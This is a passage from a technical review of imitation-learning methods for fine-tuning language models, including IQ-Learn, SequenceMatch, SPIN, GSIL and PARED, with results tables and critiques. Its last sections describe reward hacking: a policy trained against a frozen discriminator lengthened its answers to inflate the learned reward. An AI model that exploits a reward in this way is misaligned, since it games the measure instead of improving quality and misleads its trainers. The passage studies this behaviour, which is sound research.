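Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned three T5 models, with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and Gecko, a PaLM 2 model. They used GSM8K, two summarisation datasets (XSUM and TLDR) and WMT22, which has 285 million English-to-German translation examples. Training began with a short phase of plain SFT. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, the overlap in wording among a model's own answers.

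On XSUM and GSM8K, T5 models trained with IQ-Learn did slightly better than those trained with SFT, with a clearer gain on GSM8K, and their answers were considerably more diverse. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT also increased diversity, but with a much greater loss of quality, so IQ-Learn's diversity does not come simply from encouraging randomness. A bonus with a weight of 0.1 ruined the larger T5 models' summaries. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that IQ-Learn can preserve variety across whole answers, while an entropy bonus on each token also adds randomness where only one token makes sense.

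The PaLM 2 experiments varied the sampling temperature, which is a fairer way to compare methods that differ in diversity. IQ-Learn did better than SFT at low temperatures on all three tasks (GSM8K, TLDR and WMT22). At settings with lower accuracy, SFT sometimes had the better trade-off between accuracy and diversity. The translation results show how much the penalty's weight mattered. They are scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better).

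| Weight λ | Validation BLEU | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 26.9 | 32.3 |
| 0.05 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| 0.1 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| 0.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 33.7 |

Even the smallest weight gave nearly all of the improvement, so the method does not seem to need careful tuning, at least for translation. The gain of about two points is also larger than the likely noise, since two more runs with λ = 0, which should be the same as SFT, scored 32.3 and 32.8 on the test set.

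The best argument for the penalty may be its results on small datasets. When the researchers trained T5-base on small subsets of XSUM, SFT's results peaked and then got worse as the model overfitted. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT did not prevent this decline, but IQ-Learn's results did not decline. On GSM8K, IQ-Learn kept its advantage at every dataset size. Often an expert has written only a few hundred answers, so it would be useful to test this result on newer models.

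The benefit of the extra diversity is less clear. Self-BLEU counts two differently worded versions of the same idea as diverse. Wulfmeier and colleagues hoped that varied answers would help in later training on human preferences, but they did not test this.

### Do the implied rewards measure quality?

The trained scores imply a reward for every token. Wulfmeier and colleagues summed these rewards over each sampled answer and used rank correlation to compare the totals with standard measures of quality. Rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the answers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure the overlap of single words and of word pairs with a reference summary.

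| Task and measure | IQ-Learn | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR, ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The figure for GSM8K is probably low because of the task, as the researchers suggest. Accuracy depends only on the final number, while most of the reward comes from the tokens before it. A solution can read like the expert's throughout and still contain an arithmetic error.

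The contrast with SFT is less impressive than it looks, because SFT leaves the values arbitrary and a reward calculated from them was unlikely to correlate with anything. The correlations also cover answers to many different prompts, so they could partly reflect some prompts being easier than others. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that can rank several answers to the same prompt, which is harder. These rewards came from a version of IQ-Learn that also trains on the model's own answers, which the researchers found necessary for consistent correlations.

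### What on-policy data added

That version mixes some of the model's own answers into the training data. The SFT term still applies only to expert answers, while the penalty applies to both. In a test with T5-base on GSM8K, this made answers considerably more diverse but hardly more accurate.

The gain in diversity is what we would expect from the penalty. Without discounting, the penalty can be zero on all of the model's answers to a prompt only if those answers are equally probable, so applying it to the answers evens out their probabilities.

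To explain the small gain in accuracy, Wulfmeier and colleagues built a toy problem in which an agent has to walk along a row of states to a goal. One time in ten, the agent takes the wrong action by accident and leaves the row. In one variant, it can get back by choosing the right action, but the demonstrations never show this because they contain no mistakes. On-policy training let the agent learn how to get back, and its success rate was more than 11 percentage points higher than with offline training. In the other variant, the agent could not get back, and the two methods did not clearly differ.

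A model that only appends tokens is closer to the second variant. A wrong word stays in the text, and practice cannot teach the model to return to where it was before the mistake. The analogy is reasonable for a T5 model writing a short solution, but less so for a current reasoning model, which can correct a wrong step later in its answer. On-policy data may therefore help reasoning models more than the 2024 results suggest.

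On-policy data also made training much slower. With T5-base, an offline IQ-Learn update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT and 451 for GAIL, but sampling added another 443 milliseconds. The gap between offline IQ-Learn and SFT was wider with larger models. IQ-Learn's updates took 44% longer than SFT's with T5-large and 31% longer with T5-XL, though this extra time is still much less than the time sampling takes.

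The researchers trace part of GAIL's instability, which was worst on PaLM 2, to the model's control over when its answer ends. If the discriminator gives a negative reward for each token, the best strategy is to stop immediately. If the rewards are positive, each extra token increases the total, and T5-large often wrote XSUM summaries up to the length limit while their quality fell. Adding the SFT loss to GAIL's helped. Offline IQ-Learn avoids this problem because the expert decides where every training answer ends.

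### SequenceMatch: letting the model delete

Another solution is to let the model undo its mistakes. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) had already applied IQ-Learn to language models, and it added a backspace token that deletes the previous token. If the model generates "a", "b" and then a backspace, the state is "a". Deleting a token takes almost no extra compute during generation, because the program can discard its stored calculations for that token and reuse the earlier ones.

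Expert text contains no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon inserted random wrong tokens into the demonstrations, each followed by a backspace. They then trained Llama-2-7B on both the demonstrations and its own text, using a loss similar to the one above. To reduce sampling, they stored the model's text and used each piece about eight times.

One experiment used 5,000 questions about adding and subtracting in different number bases. SequenceMatch was more accurate than SFT, whether or not the SFT data included backspaces. The improvement was small when the demonstrations contained no inserted mistakes, because the model then had no examples of deletion to learn from. Some of the benefit came from the altered data rather than the new loss, since plain SFT also improved when the inserted mistakes were plausible wrong digits. When the inserted mistakes were random tokens, only SequenceMatch improved.

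When the researchers began the model's answers with wrong digits, it deleted them in all four published examples, but it did not always go on to write the correct answer. For 4354 + 33 in base 8, it deleted the wrong first digit and then wrote 4417 instead of 4407.

Cundy and Ermon also trained models to continue web pages. They measured the results with MAUVE, which compares generated text with real text (the maximum is 1), and with perplexity (lower is better).

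| Training method | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT loss | 0.85 | 6.99 |
| SFT loss with backspace token | 0.84 | 7.02 |
| SFT loss plus a penalty for repetition | 0.89 | 7.10 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 | 7.13 |

The backspace token did not help without the new loss. The MAUVE scores have a margin of error of 0.02 to 0.03, so SequenceMatch is clearly better than SFT but not clearly better than a simple penalty for repetition. With texts of up to 1,024 tokens, a SequenceMatch training step took about five times as long as an SFT step, mostly because of the more complicated loss and the sampling. For short arithmetic answers, a step took less than twice as long.

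The choice of divergence mattered more for text than for control tasks, where Garg and colleagues had found that χ² and Jensen–Shannon worked about equally well. In the arithmetic experiment, SequenceMatch reached 85% to 90% accuracy with χ² but only 60% with Jensen–Shannon, which also caused frequent gradient spikes. The Jensen–Shannon formula is undefined for rewards below about −0.69, and a language model's scores can easily imply such rewards, so Cundy and Ermon had to replace part of the formula with a straight line.

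### Few tests on newer models

There appears to be no published test of Wulfmeier and colleagues' penalty on a language model from 2025 or 2026. In their October 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues, who include Wulfmeier and Ermon, still cite the 2024 study as their evidence for offline inverse reinforcement learning. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) compares seven ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on demonstrations, including DFT and its anchored variant, but not IQ-Learn. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) trains a language model with a different offline objective, and only on a small arithmetic task.

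In the closest later test, Li and colleagues used IQ-Learn's equations after SFT instead of during it. They trained four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on 100,000 demonstrations and saved a copy of each halfway through. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding each token by how much more probable it was under the final SFT model than under the halfway copy. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting models won 55% to 67% of comparisons with the SFT models on three sets of instructions.

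Without the halfway copy, the method mostly made the models worse than SFT alone. The final model's log probability is never positive, so each extra token lowers the total reward, which favors short answers. The researchers also tried the full implied reward, including the change in value, and the win rate fell by 2 to 9 points. They describe the values as noisy, which is unsurprising because SFT never trained them. This result is a good reason to leave V out of a reward taken from an SFT model, but it is not evidence against a penalty that trains V.

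*Ambient LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler way to prevent overfitting, a modified form of SFT that needs no value function. On a small dataset, it could train for more passes than ordinary SFT before its results declined, and its average score was 20% higher in relative terms. With the full dataset, the gain was about 9%. Nobody seems to have compared it with IQ-Learn, but anyone with a small set of demonstrations could reasonably try it first, because it was tested on much newer models.

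## Self-imitation: contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers

IQ-Learn takes its reward from the scores a language model computes for each token. Two methods from 2024 apply a related idea to whole answers. They train the model to distinguish demonstrations from answers written by an earlier copy of itself. The model's own probabilities serve as the discriminator, so this training also changes what the model writes.

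Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced the first method, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The second, GSIL (generalized self-imitation learning), comes from *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024). Both work in rounds:

1. The program freezes a copy of the current model, written π_t.
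2. The copy writes an answer to each prompt in the demonstrations.
3. Training raises the model's score for the demonstrations relative to its score for the copy's answers.
4. The trained model becomes the copy for the next round.

The score is a log-ratio between the model and the copy:

f(y) = β · log [ π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ]

The score is zero for every answer at the start of a round, when the model and its copy are identical. If training triples the probability of a demonstration and β is 1, its score rises to 1.1. With a smaller β, the model's probability for an answer has to differ more from the copy's to change the score by the same amount.

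One prompt in Chen and colleagues' data was a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration included a disclaimer about having no access to current data and gave buses as the traditional choice. The starting model gave precise percentages (55% by car, 23% by public transport and so on), which it had probably made up. After one round of training, it described the options without percentages.

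### From reverse KL to two logistic terms

Xiao and colleagues derive GSIL from reverse KL, with p as the expert's distribution.

1. **The goal.** Minimise KL(π ‖ p), which is impossible to compute directly because p is unknown.
2. **Bring in the copy.** Adding and subtracting log π_t turns the goal into maximising E_π[ log(p/π_t) ] − KL(π ‖ π_t). This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is r = log(p/π_t). The reward stays fixed for the whole round because it does not depend on the model in training.
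3. **Estimate the ratio.** Density-ratio estimation means finding p/π_t without finding p or π_t separately. A classifier can do this, like the discriminator in adversarial imitation. If it trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and the copy's answers, the log-odds of its best output are exactly r.
4. **Solve for the policy.** As in RARO's derivation, the best policy is π_t · exp(r) divided by a constant. Since exp(r) is p/π_t, the best policy is p itself and the constant is 1. The reward therefore equals log(π\*/π_t), where π\* is the best policy.
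5. **Substitute.** The classifier's log-odds can now be the model's own log-ratio, so training the classifier trains the policy.

The result has one logistic term for the demonstrations y and one for the copy's answers y′:

L_GSIL = − E[ log σ( f(y) + γ ) ] − E[ log( 1 − σ( f(y′) + γ ) ) ]

As before, σ converts a number into a probability. The offset γ gives the demonstrations more weight. The derivation is exact when β is 1 and γ is 0. Xiao and colleagues add β as an adjustable setting between 0 and 1 and report that small values work better.

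SPIN's loss has a single term for each pair:

L_SPIN = − E[ log σ( f(y) − f(y′) ) ]

Chen and colleagues reach it through a game in which the new model tries to recognise the copy's answers and the copy tries to pass as the expert. The formula is the same as that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. SPIN simply assumes that the demonstration is always the better one. (An iterative form of DPO was also one of the baselines for RARO.)

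### Falling likelihood of the demonstrations

SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. The table illustrates this for one demonstration and one sample from the copy, with β = 1 and no offset.

| | Score of demonstration | Score of sample | SPIN loss | GSIL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the round | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Demonstration more likely, sample less likely | 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
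| Both less likely | −1 | −3 | 0.13 | 1.36 |

In the last row, the demonstration's probability has fallen by 63%, yet SPIN's loss is as low as in the row above. GSIL's loss is barely lower than at the start, so GSIL penalises a fall in the demonstration's likelihood, although it does not rule one out. Since all probabilities add up to 1, the probability lost by both answers must go to other answers, and SPIN's loss does not ensure that those are good.

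This happens in real training. Xiao and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers rated by GPT-4, and kept only the preferred answers as demonstrations. Under SPIN, the average score of the demonstrations fell below zero, and the samples' score fell faster. Under GSIL, the demonstrations' score rose. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw the same fall when they compared SPIN with their own method in *SPACE*. One likely cause is that a demonstration and a sample for the same prompt share many words and phrases, so pushing the sample down also pushes down parts of the demonstration.

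*Triplets Better Than Pairs*, by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports a related mismatch in SPIN's second round, where the demonstrations had higher scores than the samples but lower probabilities. A model normally assigns higher probability to its own text than to someone else's, so the lower probabilities are not a fault in themselves. But they show that a good SPIN score doesn't guarantee that the model will write anything like the demonstration.

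### Is GSIL mode-seeking?

Xiao and colleagues describe GSIL as mode-seeking, unlike SFT, because its derivation starts from reverse KL. I don't think the derivation supports this. Its fourth step replaces the policy with the best possible one, the expert, which is also the best policy under forward KL. After that step, the loss is an average over the demonstrations and the frozen copy's answers, whereas reverse KL is an average over the answers of the model as it changes.

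In *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, Goodfellow (2014) showed that when a model is trained with this kind of loss to distinguish real data from the output of a fresh copy of itself, the average gradient is exactly half that of log likelihood. GSIL with β = 1 and no offset therefore starts every round in the same direction as SFT, which minimises forward KL, and the same calculation shows that SPIN does too. Both methods differ from SFT only as the model moves away from the copy.

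The earlier example with three answers gives a more direct test. In that example, forward KL was lower for the uniform student and reverse KL was lower for the peaked one. The table gives the GSIL loss for the same expert and students, with no offset.

| Source of the samples | β | Loss for uniform student | Loss for peaked student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform student | 1 | 1.39 | 1.72 |
| Peaked student | 1 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
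| Uniform student | 0.1 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Peaked student | 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.39 |

With β = 1, the uniform student has the lower loss in both cases, as with forward KL. With β = 0.1, the student that did not write the samples always has the lower loss, so a program that fully minimised the loss in each round would alternate between the two students.

A small β makes the model overshoot. Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy after one round of SPIN is proportional to π_t · (p/π_t)^(1/β), provided the model can represent it. Suppose the expert gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the copy gives each half the time. With β = 1, the best policy matches the expert. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time under SPIN and about 95% under GSIL. Minimizing reverse KL would instead give A 60% of the time, since this student can match the expert, so the overshoot isn't mode-seeking.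 In SPIN's next round, the best policy would give B almost every time. Real training stops well before these extremes.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that SPIN's rounds steadily reduce the forward KL divergence. Their proof requires β to be at least 1, but Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in all but the last round.

So GSIL may well produce more concentrated answers than SFT, but the reason would be its small β. Xiao and colleagues support the mode-seeking claim with benchmark scores, which do not measure how varied the answers are.

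### What GSIL and SPIN achieved

Xiao and colleagues used the preferred UltraFeedback answers to train Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model that had already been through SFT. HumanEval tests programming, and ARC has multiple-choice science questions. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade conversations out of 10.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) | MT-Bench | ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.1 | 26.8 | 6.25 | 58.3 |
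| SPIN | 28.6 | 31.7 | 6.47 | 57.0 |
| GSIL, logistic loss | 31.8 | 36.6 | 6.89 | 57.8 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, and GSIL solved eight more of them than SPIN did. The researchers also tried five other classification or ratio-estimation losses in place of the logistic terms. Scores ranged from 28.8% to 31.8% on GSM8K and from 31.1% to 36.6% on HumanEval, where the lowest was slightly below SPIN's. The choice of loss within GSIL therefore matters about as much as the choice between GSIL and SPIN.

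Xiao and colleagues attribute GSIL's advantage in mathematics and code to the rising likelihood of the demonstrations. This is plausible, because a small change to a correct solution often makes it wrong, but they did not test it separately. Although the methods saw no rejected answers, the demonstrations had been chosen using GPT-4's ratings, so the data still depended on comparisons between answers.

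The safety experiment used Anthropic-HH, a set of about 170,000 conversations in which people had marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Again, only the preferred replies were used as demonstrations, this time to train Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller model. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with the preferred ones. It favored the model's replies about 60% of the time after training with GSIL, a higher rate than after SFT or SPIN.

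A perfect imitator would win about half of these comparisons. Winning 60% could mean that GSIL, by pushing the model away from its weak initial replies, made its answers better than the demonstrations. It could also mean that GPT-4 favors some feature of GSIL's style. The win rate combines helpfulness with harmlessness, so it does not show how often the model refused a dangerous request.

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on 50,000 prompts from UltraChat, with answers from an OpenAI model. The Zephyr-7B model they started from had already been trained on these demonstrations, and one more pass of SFT lowered its average score on six tests from 58.1 to 57.2. One round of SPIN instead raised the average to 60.8, and four rounds raised it to 63.2. DPO with 62,000 comparisons reached 61.3. SPIN's gains were largest on GSM8K (from 26.8% to 39.0%) and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats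 common falsehoods (from 43.7% to 54.9%).

### Several rounds

Later researchers had less success with SPIN. The table shows average scores, which are comparable only between rows with the same model and number of tests.

| Method and experiment | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, original (Zephyr-7B, 6 tests) | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 | – |
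| SPIN, in *SPACE* (Mistral-7B, 10 tests) | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| SPACE (Mistral-7B, 10 tests) | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| SPIN, in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Zephyr-7B, 10 tests) | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| T-SPIN (Zephyr-7B, 10 tests) | 38.6 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

On GSM8K, SPIN took Mistral-7B from 37.7% to 40.3% in the third round and then down to 34.7%, lower than before any training.

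Both follow-up papers attribute the problem to the pairwise loss. If the sample is identical to the demonstration, the two scores cancel, so the loss is constant and any policy is optimal. This holds for a single identical pair, but the loss need not be constant once the model matches the expert, because when answers vary, two answers drawn from the same distribution usually differ. Chen and colleagues prove that leaving the model unchanged is optimal at that point.

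Overshooting from a small β is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth of its initial value after the second round and raised β from 0.1 to 5 in the last round, which may be why their scores kept rising. They also reused samples from the previous round, which would dampen swings.

SPACE stands for self-play via noise contrastive estimation, an older technique for learning a distribution by distinguishing data from noise. With one sample per demonstration, its loss equals GSIL's logistic loss with β = 1 and no offset, so its results are good independent evidence for the two-term loss. However, part of the improvement over SPIN may come from the larger β.

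In GSIL's own experiments, the HumanEval score rose from 36.6% to 42.2% over three rounds and the MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 6.97, but the GSM8K score fell from 31.8% to 30.5%, possibly because of overfitting.

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a second comparison, between the latest samples and answers from the original model. It also removes the frozen copy from the score, leaving the plain log probability. This saves memory and bases the score directly on the probabilities the model uses to generate text. But matching the expert is no longer the best solution. The main term would push a model that already matched the expert toward making all answers equally likely, because the rarer answer in each pair would get the stronger push upward. The comparison with the original model may limit this, and the published scores show no sign of damage over five rounds.

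### The cost of a round

On eight A100 GPUs, generating SPIN's 50,000 answers took 1.45 hours per round. Training took 4.3 hours in the first round and 8.6 in each later round, because the reused samples doubled the dataset. All four rounds took about 36 hours, or 288 GPU-hours. A SPACE round on eight H100 GPUs took 0.8 hours for generation and 3.2 for training.

Sampling takes a small share of the total compute because it happens once per round, rather than at every update as in adversarial imitation. Chen and colleagues say that the training itself takes the same compute as SFT. For the same number of demonstrations, that seems too low, because computing SPIN's loss requires the probabilities of two answers under two models, while SFT requires only the probability of one answer under one model.

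Extra samples per demonstration bring little benefit. With three instead of one, a SPACE round took 11.3 hours instead of 4.0, but the average score was only about one point higher after the first round and identical after the third. Generating fresh samples for a new round helps more. Chen and colleagues and the SPACE researchers both found that with longer training on the first round's samples, performance levelled off below the result of a second round.

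### Cases where SFT did better

The original argument for SPIN was that further SFT on the same data had stopped helping. That result depends heavily on how the SFT was done. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, another pass over UltraChat lowered Zephyr-7B's GSM8K score from 26.8% to 25.9%. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, SFT on the same dataset raised the same model's score from 25.9% to 42.3%, which is higher than the score from any round of SPIN or T-SPIN. The cause of the difference is unclear, but it makes Chen and colleagues' SFT baseline look weak.

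With 200,000 demonstrations, SFT averaged 42.0 on the ten tests. With 50,000, it averaged 40.7, about the same as SPIN after five rounds with 50,000, while SPIN's best round averaged 41.1. T-SPIN reached 43.5, also with 50,000, but about four fifths of its lead over the larger SFT run came from one test, IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. It is therefore too broad to say that T-SPIN is better than SFT with a quarter of the data.

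Li and colleagues compared SPIN with SFT on Mistral-7B and two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, using the same 50,000 demonstrations for every method. Across the 12 combinations of three models and four multiple-choice tests, SPIN scored lower than SFT in nine after one round and in four after three rounds. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, Qwen3-4B scored 69.7% after SFT and 68.3% after three rounds of SPIN.

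They also found that SPIN's gradients started at a size of around 10,000 and soon shrank to about 0.0001. We would expect this when a discriminator's task is too easy. Once the model separates most pairs by a wide margin, the logistic loss is almost flat and training nearly stops.

Li and colleagues' own method, SPIF, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, which pulls the demonstrations' scores toward 0.5 and the samples' toward −0.5. After three rounds, its average was 1.8 points above SFT for Qwen3-4B and 0.7 points above for Qwen3-14B. They credit the bounded scores for its stability. With their β of 0.001, however, a score of 0.5 requires a log-ratio of 500, which most demonstrations probably cannot reach even if the model assigns every token a probability of 1, so the targets may do little to limit training. A separate penalty for moving away from the copy does more to limit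 how far the model changes, but removing it lowered three of the four scores by less than half a point.

The small gains on Qwen3 may also reflect the data. UltraChat's answers came from an older OpenAI model, and a recent model will often write something as good or better. Li and colleagues point out that the label "demonstration is better" is then ambiguous or wrong. SFT on such data teaches the model a mediocre answer, while SPIN and GSIL also train it to avoid its own good answer. It would be sensible to have someone compare a few hundred demonstrations with the model's answers before using either method with a strong model.

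## Reward models learned from demonstrations and how policies exploit them

Some methods use the demonstrations to train an explicit reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Unlike SPIN and GSIL, these methods leave a separate reward model that can be reused after training. Developers can use it to score several answers to the same prompt and give the user only the highest-scoring one (best-of-N selection), or to train another policy. If the model is simple enough, people can also read from its weights which properties of an answer it rewards.

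Reward models can improve a language model's output at the time of use. In their 2025 survey, Sun and van der Schaar call this a unique advantage of reward models and compare it to the search that Go programs run before each move. It is not quite unique, since taking the most common of several sampled answers also works for problems with one correct answer, though that method doesn't help with a letter or a story.

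A policy can exploit an explicit reward by raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Rewards learned from demonstrations are especially vulnerable because they measure how much an answer resembles the expert's, and a policy can achieve some of that resemblance by matching only length or layout.

### Learning a reward and a policy together

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) posed the same problem as RARO more than a year earlier. The problem is to find the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. As in RARO, β is the weight of the KL penalty.

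Li and colleagues give a toy example with one prompt and three answers, to which the starting model gives equal probability. The only demonstration is the third answer. SFT would raise its probability to 100%. If the reward cannot exceed R, inverse reinforcement learning raises it to exp(R/β) / (2 + exp(R/β)), which is 79% when R is twice β, and the other two answers keep about 11% each. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a pretrained model has learned useful things that a small dataset leaves out. But the other answers keep this much probability only because the limit on the reward is low relative to β. If R is ten times β, the third answer gets more than 99.9%, almost the same as with SFT.

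The explicit version of their method trains a reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's answers, trains the policy on that reward, and repeats. In the experiment, they ran this cycle only once, with a 1B-parameter reward model and a 1.4B-parameter policy. Their convergence proof does not guarantee a good result after one cycle, because one term of its error bound shrinks only as the number of cycles grows. The demonstrations were the 10,000 preferred replies in Anthropic-HH that a separate 7B reward model had scored highest. The trained policy beat SFT, but the same 7B model graded the answers, so the test mainly measured which method better reproduced that model's preferences.

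The implicit version needs no reward model. It uses the same kind of log-ratio score as SPIN, and it is identical to SPIN if the policy generates answers only once. Generating them more often made little difference. After the same amount of training, Zephyr-7B averaged 61.02 on six tests with two rounds of SPIN, 61.03 when it generated new answers ten times and 60.25 when it did so 16 times. The paper's main result, a rise from 59.5 to 61.03, comes from this version, so it is not evidence that an explicit reward helps.

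Results on held-out pairs of replies are a better argument for reward learning. After SFT on the preferred replies, the model gave the rejected ones a higher probability. Both versions of Li and colleagues' method made the preferred replies more probable than the rejected ones, although neither had trained on a rejected reply. The explicit version takes about twice as long as SFT, plus the time to generate answers, and must hold two models in memory.

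### Shortcuts in a classifier of expert and model text

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar avoided alternating training by fitting a classifier once and freezing it. They then used its log-odds for best-of-N selection. The difficult choice was which responses to train the classifier to distinguish.

Sun and van der Schaar trained their classifier with the SFT model's answers as positive examples and the initial model's answers as negative ones. They didn't use the demonstrations as positive examples because those came from GPT-4, while the model being trained was GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness. A classifier can tell GPT-4's text from a small model's by a frequently used verb or a formatting pattern, which doesn't help it choose among candidates from the same small model. The two sets of answers they used come from nearly the same model, so the classifier has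 fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

This version selected better answers than classifiers trained on the demonstrations themselves. With GPT-4 as the judge, its selections beat ordinary SFT answers in 68% of comparisons on harmlessness and lost in 18%. On helpfulness, they won 93% and lost 3%. Its results against a reward model trained on preference comparisons were mixed, with 42% wins and 23% losses on harmlessness but 32% wins and 38% losses on helpfulness. These results are from 2024 and used very small models. The evidence that the classifiers learned shortcuts is also indirect, because it comes from their worse selections rather than from inspecting what they had learned.

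The method is also limited in principle. The best possible classifier for these two sets has log-odds of log(π_SFT/π₀), where π_SFT is the SFT model and π₀ the initial one. Anyone with both models can calculate this ratio without training a classifier. The reward therefore contains no information about the demonstrations beyond what SFT learned. It can move the policy further in the direction SFT took, which evidently helped here, but it would also reinforce anything SFT got wrong.

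### PARED: a reward from eight features

A later method limits shortcuts by restricting what the discriminator can observe. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, call it PARED, for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations. It reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which the language model Gemma-3-27B assigns on a scale from 1 to 10;
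- the shares of five topics, which a statistical program finds from the words in the answers;
- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights and a constant. The reward is log D. A discriminator of this form can do no better than chance once the policy matches the expert on the averages of all 44 quantities, even if the texts differ in other ways.

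Training first fits the discriminator to demonstrations and to answers from the starting model. Then, in each round, the policy writes four answers per prompt, the program refits the discriminator, and GRPO updates the policy with a KL penalty. Half the weight in each refit goes to the original data and half to answers from the last 30 steps, paired with demonstrations for the same prompts.

GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for the main experiment, although the paper's title refers to humans. It answered prompts from Anthropic-HH once for an adult and once for a child, and each audience had its own discriminator. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained policy's answers with the original model's in both orders, and the researchers left out comparisons where the two verdicts disagreed.

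| Method | Starting point | Wins with 4,000 demonstrations (%) | Wins with 500 demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Original model | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| DPO | Original model | 46.9 | – |
| Average of the two quality scores as the reward | Original model | 72.4 | – |
| PARED | Original model | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| DPO | SFT model | 82.0 | – |
| Average of the two quality scores as the reward | SFT model | 73.8 | – |
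| PARED | SFT model | 85.8 | 65.5 |

With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT beats PARED alone, and PARED works best when run after SFT. With 500, PARED beats SFT whether or not it starts from an SFT model, and running SFT first adds almost nothing. Each figure has a margin of error of 3 to 5 points.

The DPO baseline is much like a single round of SPIN, with stored model answers as the samples. Its score after SFT is close to PARED's, and their margins of error overlap. The baseline trained for 250 steps with batches of 16 pairs, while PARED trained for 1,250 steps with batches of 64, so more training might have closed the gap.

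The rows for the average quality score test whether the demonstrations matter. Starting from the original model, maximising Gemma-3-27B's two scores worked as well as PARED, which suggests that the improvement there came from the scores and not from the demonstrations. Starting from the model after SFT, PARED was 12 points better. But with Gemma-3-4B as the policy, maximising the scores after SFT won 75.9% of comparisons, while PARED won only 61.8%. Wiliński and colleagues describe PARED as learning from demonstrations alone, which is true in the sense that nobody has to compare answers for the task, but a 27B model's scores for every answer are still a lot of outside information.

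On UltraFeedback prompts, with 4,000 demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED had a win rate of 71.7% when training started from the original model and 66.6% when it started after SFT. SFT alone had a win rate of 56.1%. An SFT stage before PARED therefore does not always help, even with the larger dataset.

Best-of-N selection, with candidates from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, worked less well than training. The discriminators easily separated that model's answers from the demonstrations, with an AUC of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. (AUC is the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random model answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But the candidate they scored highest out of 16 beat another picked at random only 54% of the time for adults, which could be chance, and 63% for children.

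Wiliński and colleagues blame a lack of variety among the candidates. The shortcut problem may be another reason. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, with and without the instructions for the expert, the AUC was only 0.68, compared with about 0.87 in the main test with both audiences pooled. Much of the discriminator's success therefore seems to come from detecting which model wrote an answer, even though it uses only eight features.

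### How the policy exploited length

Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies against a frozen discriminator. The policy's answers averaged 574 tokens after SFT and grew to an average of 1,480 during this training, while the demonstrations averaged 532.

The frozen discriminator's weights explain why. For adults, they were 2.57 on length and 2.75 on length squared. When an answer grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, its scaled length rises from 0.28 to 0.72, and these two terms add about 2.4 to the log-odds. Ignoring the products of length with other features, that would raise D from 0.5 to about 0.91 with no other change to the answer.

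The AUC fell to 0.076, so the discriminator scored the policy's answers above the demonstrations 92% of the time. A policy that imitated the expert perfectly would bring the AUC to 0.5. A much lower value is a useful warning sign when training against a frozen reward, because it shows that the policy has overshot.

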